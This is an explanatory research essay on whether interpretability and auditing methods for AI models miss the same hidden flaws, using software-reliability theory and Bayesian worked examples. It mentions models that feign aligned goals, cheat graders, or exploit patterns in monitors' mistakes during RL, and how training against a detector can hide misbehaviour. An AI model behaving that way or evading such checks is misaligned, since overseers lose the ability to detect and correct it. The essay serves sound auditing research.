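All three tools made Opus more likely to miss a real effect, although they also made it better at rejecting edits that had none. With the transcript alone, Opus missed 27% of real effects. The three tools corrected these misses for at most 3.6% + 2.9% + 3.1% = 9.6% of real effects, even if each tool corrected different ones. Opus therefore missed the same effects, at least 17% of the total, whichever tool it used. If the misses with the three tools had been independent, Opus would have missed only 0.31 × 0.37 × 0.34, or about 4%, with every tool.

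This dependence probably comes mainly from the shared reader and transcript. Each tool changed only 8% to 16% of the answers, so most of Opus's original mistakes remained. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. So although the calculation shows that an auditor who gives a new tool to the same reader can't treat the result as an independent check, it doesn't show that the tools themselves have the same blind spots.

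CHIVE's behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations, which these tools could read more easily. They still consider the result discouraging for cases where nobody can check the answer by experiment.

### Judging overlap without measuring it

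Dung and Mai (2025) ask a broader version of the same question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions in which they might fail, including sudden jumps in AI capability and models that learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.

One paper concludes that three common techniques share almost all of their failure conditions: training a model on feedback from people, from another AI system and from a weaker supervisor. All three assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

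Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements based on argument and earlier research. A shared entry means that two techniques are vulnerable to the same condition, but it doesn't indicate how often they would fail together.

The table's only row for interpretability covers representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts such as honesty and uses them to change a model's behaviour. The authors think early deception could undermine this technique. Their detailed analysis also lists dangerous generalisation from training as a weakness, but their later discussion mentions only deception. Either way, they expect representation engineering to have fewer weaknesses than the feedback techniques, which is a reason to use both. But because the table covers only one interpretability technique, it can't show whether a probe and a sparse autoencoder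 would miss the same flaws.

### Evidence that different signals help

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that some interpretability methods have different weaknesses. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input also contained information that the rule ignored. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others were not trained to explain it.

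GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. Another language model then applied that rule to new inputs. The percentages show how often it predicted the hidden-rule model's decision correctly:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
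| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking a model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were true. When they were missing or false, gradient attribution improved predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while the sparse autoencoder and logit lens made little difference.

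To find out why, the researchers measured what each method's scores depended on in one scenario. Whether a piece of information affected the decision explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens and almost none for the sparse autoencoder. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected which information the input contained. Scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder therefore revealed little about whether information affected the decision, a weakness that gradient attribution largely avoided.

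Zhong and colleagues report averages over many models, not which models each method got wrong, so their results can't show how often the methods fail together. Predictions with relevance patching were wrong 3% of the time on rules that used one piece of information and 39% of the time on rules that used four. With the sparse autoencoder, the figures were 6% and 42%. Gradient attribution had trouble with the same kinds of rule as the other methods. Even if the errors of relevance patching and the sparse autoencoder were independent among rules of the same complexity, both predictions would be wrong 7.1% of the time overall, compared with 5.1% if the errors were independent across all rules.

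AuditBench offers another example of complementary weaknesses. Chat alone was much better than Petri at finding the model that protected animals, but much worse at finding the one that agreed with mistaken users. Suppose these two behaviours are equally common and that separate runs on the same behaviour are independent. Then two runs with chat alone would both miss the behaviour 27% of the time, two runs with Petri 15%, and one run with each 14.5%. The last figure would be 15.6% if the two tools' misses were independent overall, so their misses are slightly negatively correlated. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast, and neither tool examines the model's internals.

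Szablewski and colleagues found a more general sign that interpretability methods can differ. Habits were harder to find in test models made by imitation or by changing the original training, but no other training method consistently made habits easier or harder to find with all four interpretability methods. If the same features of a model determined the difficulty for every interpretability method, the results should have been more consistent.

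## How much does a clean result from a held-out interpretability method add?

A clean result from a held-out method is good evidence only if the method can catch the flaws that earlier checks missed, and its average miss rate doesn't show whether it can. In the example below, a clean result from a second test that is right 90% of the time can raise the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 90%, or lower it slightly.

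### Interpretability as a test set

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit models on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end, to measure the chosen model's performance. The test set gives a fair measurement because nobody has adjusted the model to suit it.

Some AI safety researchers want to use interpretability in the same way. A developer would train and correct a model using only its behaviour, and look inside it only at the final audit. These researchers worry mainly about models that have learned to give answers that merely look right to graders. Behavioural tests may not distinguish such a model from one that does the task properly, but examining its internal computations might.

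The case for waiting until the end rests on the risks of training against a detector. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts such training only under certain conditions and agrees that it deserves its bad reputation. The essay quotes two warnings. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers would lose their means of finding out when a model misbehaves. Training against one detector may also weaken others that the developer never used.

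Some methods may be used in training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, plans to use its tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data, which it calls intentional design. It attributes many earlier failures to trying to counteract what training was teaching the model, and intends to avoid doing so. The post *closed source evaluations* proposes that outside evaluators keep their interpretability tools secret. The evaluators would learn how well the tools predict behaviour and which kinds of failure the tools don't yet cover. Somebody would have to monitor the evaluators, but the post's author bets that this is easier than building tools that can withstand optimisation.

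Holding out a method is also only useful if the method works. Some researchers who want to study interpretability in training doubt that current methods are reliable enough for a final test, and say they don't yet trust any lie detector.

### Rejecting a model is different from training it to pass

Supporters of held-out methods illustrate the difference with a simple calculation. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended, and the rest produce flawed models. A test gives the right verdict on 90% of each kind.

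Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are flawed, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned.

This 50% applies if the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another idea picked at random. About 18% of models pass, so the developer would need five or six attempts on average. But if the developer trains every model to pass, flawed models may learn to pass as well. The chance that a passing model is aligned could then stay close to the original 10%, though calculating it exactly would require knowing how the training changes the model.

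Supporters compare this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Somebody who asks strangers in the street without warning will probably find a real French speaker. With the same test, somebody who puts the sentence on a poster and offers a large reward will mostly meet people who have looked up the translation.

Real developers use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, rather than picking ideas at random. A test used this way is closer to a validation set, and a developer can gradually tailor a model to it without meaning to. Experience in machine learning suggests this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

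The ideas may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, there is still a 50% chance that it is aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. An auditor who sees only the model that passed would overestimate the chance that it is aligned, so the auditor needs to know how many models the developer rejected before it.

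The result also depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as flawed ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%. Supporters of held-out methods answer that several decent detectors could together be as good as one excellent detector, provided they are independent. Passing seven such independent tests would raise the chance from 1% to 56%. But if each test after the first mostly repeated what the earlier tests had found, and so multiplied the odds by only 1.2 instead of 2, it would take 23 tests to get above 50%. The proposal therefore depends on the same assumption as N-version programming, that failures are independent.

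### What if training on the test makes more models aligned?

Critics reply that holding a test back is not always the better policy. Training on a test may make it less informative, but may also make more models aligned, and both effects matter. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × P(pass, if aligned) / P(pass, if flawed).

In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even, or 50%. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1, and the developer does equally well only if the training also raises the proportion of aligned models from 10% to 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a rise to 25% is enough.

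The cost of training also matters, because a developer who can afford to train only one model can't discard it and try again. In the example, a test held back until the end would reject that model 82% of the time, and a developer who had to release it anyway would gain nothing from the test. Training on the test would be better for this developer if it raised the proportion of aligned models to even 30%.

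The critics are right that neither policy is always better, and their argument gives developers a reason to use some methods in training. Developers still need to keep other methods in reserve, because they can't use a test they have trained on to find out whether the proportion of aligned models has risen to 30% or stayed at 10%. Nearly every model now passes that test, so measuring the proportion requires a method that training has not affected. The critics accept this, and advise anyone who only wants to measure alignment to keep the test out of training.

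They also suggest that a good test is better used on disposable models, to learn which training ideas to drop. Suppose each idea produces either only aligned models or only flawed ones. If three models made from the same idea all pass, the odds that the idea works rise from 1:9 to 81:1, or about 99%. But this assumes the three results are independent. If a bad idea always produces the same flaw, and the test always misses that flaw, three passes are no more evidence than one.

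### Adding a held-out test

Now suppose that the developer has used test A to select models and applies a held-out test, B, to those that passed. B is also right about 90% of aligned models and 90% of flawed ones. Of the original 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 flawed ones have passed A. If B's false alarms are unrelated to A's, B passes 81 of the 90 aligned models. The number of flawed models it passes depends on how far its misses overlap with A's:

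| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Aligned models that pass both | Flawed models that pass both | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 (independent) | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Half | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| 9 in 10 | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| All | 81 | 90 | 47% |

B misses 10% of all flawed models in every row, so its score on a general benchmark would be the same each time. An auditor who knows only that A and B are each right 90% of the time can't tell which row applies.

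If B misses everything that A missed, the chance falls below 50% because B still rejects some aligned models but no longer catches any flawed ones. If B's false alarms also matched A's, using B would be the same as running A again. It would pass all 90 aligned models, and the chance would stay at exactly 50%.

Overlap also lowers the share of B's alarms that are correct. If the misses are independent, B raises an alarm on 81 flawed models and 9 aligned ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If B misses half of the flawed models that A missed, 83% are correct. If B misses all of them, all of its alarms are false.

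### How often does B miss what A missed?

A general rule gives B's miss rate on the flawed models that have passed A. As before, let mA(z) and mB(z) be the probabilities that A and B miss flaw z. The probability of a joint miss is the product of the two average miss rates plus their covariance. Dividing this by E[mA], the probability that A misses a flaw, gives

P(B misses, given that A missed) = E[mB] + Cov(mA, mB) / E[mA].

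Littlewood and colleagues proved that method B is more likely to miss a fault that method A missed than a fault in general if and only if their probabilities of missing each fault have a positive covariance across faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the same rule for two programs, with failures in place of misses.

It doesn't take much variation in difficulty to halve the value of a test in this way. Suppose A and B always catch four-fifths of flaws, and each has an even chance of missing any of the rest. Each then misses 10% of flaws on average. The probability of a joint miss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and B's miss rate on the models that passed A is

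0.1 + 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.5.

This is the row of the table in which a clean result from both tests means a 64% chance that the model is aligned.

The reason is that A changes the mixture of flaws that B has to deal with. Suppose there are only two kinds of flaw, equally common, and A misses 2% of one kind and 18% of the other. Among the flawed models that pass A, the harder kind is nine times as common as the easier one. If B misses 5% of the easier kind and 15% of the harder kind, its average on a benchmark with equal numbers of each is 10%. On the models that passed A, it misses

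0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15% = 14%.

If B's two miss rates were swapped, its benchmark average would still be 10%, but it would miss only 6% of the flawed models that reach it.

B's benchmark score therefore overstates its power in the audit whenever the covariance is positive. Even a small covariance can greatly reduce that power if A is a good test, because the rule divides the covariance by A's miss rate. If A misses only 1% of flaws and B misses 10%, a covariance of 0.004 raises B's miss rate on the flaws that A misses to 50%.

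The railway signalling experiment illustrates the rule with real people. Testing was less effective than code checking on average, but it was the better method to apply after a code check. Based on the published averages, a second code checker would miss 57% of the faults that the first had missed, while a tester would miss 44%.

### How far does the comparison with N-version programming hold?

The effect of uneven difficulty applies directly to interpretability methods. It requires only that some flaws are harder for a method to detect than others, whether the flaws are in code or in a neural network. Two probes trained on different samples of the same kind of data are like two versions written by the same development method. Even if they were independent on any given flaw, they would miss flaws together more often than the product of their average miss rates. Real interpretability methods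 may not even be independent on a given flaw, since they can share activations, examples or a language model that reads their results.

The comparison with N-version programming is weaker for interpretability methods that work in different ways. Eckhardt and Lee treated versions as random draws from one population of possible programs, which let them prove that failures are positively dependent. An auditor instead chooses methods deliberately from a short list, say a probe and a sparse autoencoder. Littlewood and Miller's model of forced diversity fits this choice better, and it allows the covariance between failures to be negative. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that two different methods will tend to miss the same flaws. The reason to expect it is that, in experiments, changing the programming language or the AI developer usually left much of the dependence in place.

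Averages over a population are also less useful to an auditor with one particular set of methods. The 27 versions in the Knight–Leveson experiment formed 351 pairs, and the overlap in failures within a pair ranged from complete to none. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three versions in that experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions, although voting helped greatly on average. Four interpretability methods form only six pairs, and their average could be a poor guide to the pair that matters in a given audit.

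AI models may also have few serious flaws, with little in common between them. Knight and Leveson ran their programs on a million inputs of the same general kind, which was enough for a pattern of coincident failures to emerge. An audit examines one model, which might have a single serious flaw of a kind that no one has studied. The joint miss rate then depends on which flaws the auditor considers likely, and the auditor may have little evidence for that judgment. Even in the railway experiment, which used realistic faults, the covariance was +0.004 for one program and −0.038 for the other, and one or two unusual faults could have changed the sign.

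The largest difference from the N-version experiment is that AI developers change a model in response to alarms. The 27 programs stayed the same throughout the million runs, but an AI developer may use method A to find a flaw, retrain the model and run A again. If the retraining removes every flaw that A can detect, any flaws left are ones that A misses. A clean result from A at the final audit then adds no new evidence, so any new evidence must come from the methods the developer kept back.

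Popov and Littlewood studied a similar process in software. They found that correcting two versions with the same test cases can make their previously independent failures dependent, even on a single known input. The effect is strongest in back-to-back testing, in which testers run two versions side by side and look for disagreements. In the worst case, the versions give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, so the testers never notice. Removing every failure that affects only one version then makes each version more reliable, but the pair still fails together exactly as often as before.

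Their main results assume that every correction works, which nobody can take for granted when retraining an AI model. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious policy of treating a program as new after each correction and counting only the tests it has passed since then. Their reason is that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction could do.

In an audit, this policy would mean repeating the checks on the retrained model. That creates a problem if the held-out method raised the alarm. Suppose B finds a flaw at the final audit, and the developer retrains the model until B finds nothing. The developer has then used B to guide the corrections, so B's clean result no longer has the value calculated in the table. The developer would have to use another method from the reserve, or discard the model and start again, as in the original argument for held-out methods.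 A developer with only one held-out method would have to discard the model to keep that method held out after acting on its alarm.

### Dependence without a number

We can predict from the software experiments that interpretability methods' misses will be dependent, but not how strongly. Compared with what independence predicts, coincident failures were ten times as frequent in the Knight–Leveson experiment and slightly less frequent in the Hong Kong one. An auditor can't transfer either ratio to a probe and a sparse autoencoder. Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems* points out that even within software, people can't rationally settle the dispute over design diversity until they agree on how to estimate its benefit in a given situation.

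A method that is strong where the others are weak could do better than independence. Suppose A misses 10% of flaws, and the auditor can add only one of two held-out methods. Method C misses just 5% of all flaws, but A misses every one of those too. Method D misses 20% of all flaws, but only 5% of the ones that A missed. If both raise false alarms on 10% of aligned models, the earlier calculation gives these results:

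| Held-out method | Misses among all flaws | Misses among flaws that A missed | Chance that a model passing A and the held-out method is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5% | 50% | 64% |
| D | 20% | 5% | 95% |

D is a much better choice for this audit than C, even though C would look four times as good on a general benchmark. D also does better than it would if its misses were independent of A's. It would then miss 20% of the flaws that got past A, as it does of flaws in general, and the chance would be only 82%. Gradient attribution might complement a sparse autoencoder or logit lens as D complements A, but the averages reported in *Pando* aren't enough to confirm this.

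## How can shared misses be measured before a final audit?

Auditors can estimate how often interpretability methods miss the same flaw by running them all on test models with planted flaws and counting the joint misses. It is hard to find enough different kinds of flaw, and to know whether planted flaws resemble natural ones.

### Counting joint misses

Researchers first need to confirm that every test model has its flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. If a model lacks its supposed flaw, every method will be scored as missing it, so ten such models in a set of 200 would add ten joint misses that aren't failures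 of the methods.

The researchers then decide what counts as an alarm for each method, and measure how often it raises one on sound models. Otherwise a method could score perfectly by flagging everything. Finally, they run every method on every flawed model and record a hit or a miss. Here are some invented results for 200 models:

| | B misses | B finds the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
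| A finds the flaw | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Method A misses the flaws in 20 of the 200 models (10%), and method B misses them in 30 (15%). If their misses were independent, we would expect both methods to miss the flaws in 3 models (1.5%), but both miss them in 12, four times as many. B therefore misses 60% of the 20 models that got past A, and this is the relevant miss rate if B is the held-out method.

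A correlation coefficient summarises the table in one number. With a and b for the two miss rates and j for the joint miss rate, it is

φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

Like the covariance, φ is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the methods tend to miss the same flaws. In the example, φ is 0.42. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of models gives a z statistic of about 5.9, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

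The coefficient is easy to misread when misses are rare. With miss rates of 10% and 15%, φ can't be higher than 0.79, even if B misses everything that A misses. If the methods never miss the same flaw, which is the best possible result, φ is only −0.14. If one method never misses, φ is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. The auditor should then report how many models that method examined, not a correlation of zero.

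With three or more methods, the most useful number is how many models all of them missed. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that the average correlation between pairs of AI monitors barely predicted how much combining them helped.

*Theoria* (2026) includes a table of this kind for three ways of checking solutions to problems. One works step by step, and the other two judge a solution as a whole. At least one method was wrong on each of 15 problems, and all three were wrong on 2 of them. The paper describes the errors as largely separate because the overlap is far from complete, but independence is a stricter standard. The comparison covered at least 105 problems, so even if each method had been wrong on 15 of them, independent errors would have made all three wrong together on an average of at most about 0.3 problems. The observed 2 is higher, but it is too small a number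 to prove much.

### What the separate miss rates guarantee

Even without a table of joint misses, the separate miss rates set limits on the joint rate:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b).

The share of flaws that both methods miss can't exceed the better method's miss rate, because every shared miss is also a miss by the better method. The lower limit matters only for poor methods, whose miss rates add up to more than 100%. If A misses 60% of flaws and B misses 70%, the rates add up to 130%, so A and B must miss at least 30% of the flaws in common.

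If two methods each miss 10% of flaws, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It would be 1% if the misses were independent, but the separate miss rates can't show whether they are. Adding more methods with the same miss rate doesn't lower the 10% limit, because they could all miss the same flaws. Measuring the overlap between even one pair can lower it. If 2% of flaws are missed by both A and B, then at most 2% can be missed by A, B and every other method used.

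### How many flawed models are enough?

Suppose two methods examine n flawed models and never miss the same one. If the true joint miss rate is j and the models are independent cases, the probability of this result is (1 − j)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of j at which that probability falls to 5%. For large n it is approximately

j = 3 / n.

Supporting a joint miss rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 flawed models. If some joint misses do occur, it takes more:

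| Joint misses observed | Models needed to support a joint rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

Even good methods may fail this test. If the true joint miss rate is exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no joint misses in 300 models is only 5%. A clean result is likely only if the true rate is well below the rate the auditor wants to support. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 74%.

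Dependent methods can look independent in a small test. Suppose A and B each miss 10% of flaws and the auditor has 30 test models. If the methods are independent, they will probably have no joint misses. But if B misses half of what A misses, the joint rate is 5%, and the auditor still has a 21% chance of seeing no joint misses.

### Many models, few kinds of flaw

The 3/n rule assumes that each test model provides separate evidence. Models with the same kind of flaw don't, because if two methods both miss one of them, they will probably both miss the others. Suppose 300 test models cover 15 kinds of flaw, with 20 models of each kind, and that the results for two models of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth

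300 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 29

independent cases. With no joint misses, the upper limit would be about 10%, not 1%.

Existing sets of test models have this problem. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 behaviours. If two methods never missed the same model, the upper limit on their rate of shared misses would be about 5% counting all 56 models separately, but 19% counting only the 14 behaviours. Zhong and colleagues showed that training hundreds of small test models is practical, but all 720 of theirs follow decision rules of the same general form. They trained 20 for each combination of rule complexity, scenario and type of explanation. Finding no shared misses across all 720 would be strong evidence about rules of that form, but little evidence about a model that flatters its users.

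Retraining a test model on the same data in a different order adds especially little. When Szablewski and colleagues did this with one of their planted habits, the interpretability results hardly changed. The results often varied a lot when they changed the training method, the original model or the source of the training data. Someone with a limited budget should therefore spend it on new kinds of flaw and new ways of planting them.

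### Butler and Finelli's limit

Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the extreme reliability that aircraft software needs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

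Redundant programs don't avoid this problem, because their joint failures are just as rare and would still have to be measured. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could refute a model of independent failures but never confirm one for extremely reliable software.

They also showed how misleading a test record with no joint failures can be. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate about 3 system failures in 100 million hours, but the true rate would be about 300 times higher.

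Current interpretability methods miss flaws often enough for researchers to measure their joint miss rate with hundreds of test models, so an AI audit doesn't usually face the million-year problem. The warnings about clean records and extrapolation still apply. If four methods each miss 10% of flaws, multiplying their miss rates gives a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. Confirming that figure directly would take about 30,000 independent flawed models.

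### Training against one method

A table of joint misses shows how methods perform before any of them has influenced the model. If a developer trains against A, the flaws that remain may be harder for B to find than the ones in the table. A participant in an online discussion of training against monitors proposed measuring this by taking several methods that detect flaws in test models and training the models against just one. Researchers would then measure how much less often the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

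In the second measurement, B's miss rate can rise even if training against A has not made any flaws harder for B to find. Suppose B misses 10 of 100 flawed models before the training. Training against A then corrects 60 of them, and B misses 10 of the remaining 40, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 25%. If these are the same 10 models as before, the rate rose only because the training removed flaws that B would have caught anyway. But if B had caught most of these 10 before, the training has made their flaws harder for B to find. Researchers therefore need to record B's result on each model before and after training, and they should also train a comparison group without using A.

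No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. The closest is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which researchers trained models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When they kept updating the probes during training, the models' behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could detect the unwanted property about as well as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy.

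These results are encouraging because they show that training against a probe does not always hide a property from later probes. But the new detector was the same kind as the old one, and the researchers could retrain it on the changed model. They did not test whether a sparse autoencoder or gradient attribution would catch the misbehaviour that remained.

A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when a monitor detected cheating. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random reduced cheating as much as or more than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model could exploit patterns in the real monitors' mistakes.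 The study did not include held-out methods, but it suggests that auditors should measure joint misses again after the developer has trained against one of the methods.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main weakness of this approach is that the flaws researchers plant may be easier to find than natural ones, or more like each other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 test models with the models they were made from. They took the average difference in activations on the first few words of unrelated text, translated it into words and sample responses, and gave these to an AI investigator. With these and five test prompts, the investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the activation differences had 50 prompts and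 identified it for 39%.

General conversational training left few or no such traces. If two methods both rely on these traces, the table could show no joint misses even though both would miss the same natural flaws.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results when they used equal amounts of related and unrelated data. In eight comparisons, mixing made habits harder for an activation oracle to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Training new models to imitate existing test models had a larger effect, reducing the oracle's average success rate from 41% to 16%. Comparing a test model with the original generally gave the best results, but auditors often can't do this with a real system.

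Clumsy training can make a planted flaw harder to find, so an auditor can't correct for unrealistic test models by simply assuming that natural flaws are harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a good test model should show its flaw while keeping its general abilities and writing naturally. When they examined 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

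Unrealistic test models can also distort the estimate of dependence. Suppose half of the test models have obvious flaws, which A and B each miss 5% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each misses 45% of the time. Within each half, the misses are independent. Over the whole set, each method misses 25% and both miss about 10%, compared with the 6% that independence predicts. If natural flaws all resemble the subtle half, misses on them are independent, but the joint rate is 20%, twice the rate in the table. Neither φ nor the joint rate then carries over from the test set to natural flaws. Reporting results separately for each way of planting flaws would at least reveal the difference. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using many construction methods and reporting how strongly each model shows its flaw, because a stronger flaw may be easier to find.

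### What an auditor could report instead

An auditor who can't justify assuming that two methods fail independently can still report their results on test models. Suppose methods A and B examined 120 test models covering 40 kinds of flaw, planted in three ways, and never missed the same kind. The auditor could report these numbers, each method's misses and false alarms, and the results for each way of planting flaws. The auditor should also list what the methods have in common, such as activations, labelled examples or a language model that reads their output, and state whether the developer had trained against any of them.

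If the auditor counts kinds of flaw instead of models, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 7%. The auditor can use this limit in place of the product of the two miss rates. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models were aligned and 81 of those passed both tests. If up to 7% of the 900 flawed models (63) also pass both, the chance that a passing model is aligned could be as low as 56%, compared with 90% under independence. To support the 90% figure without assuming independence, the auditor would need about 300 kinds of flaw with no joint misses, and would still have to argue that natural flaws are like the planted ones.
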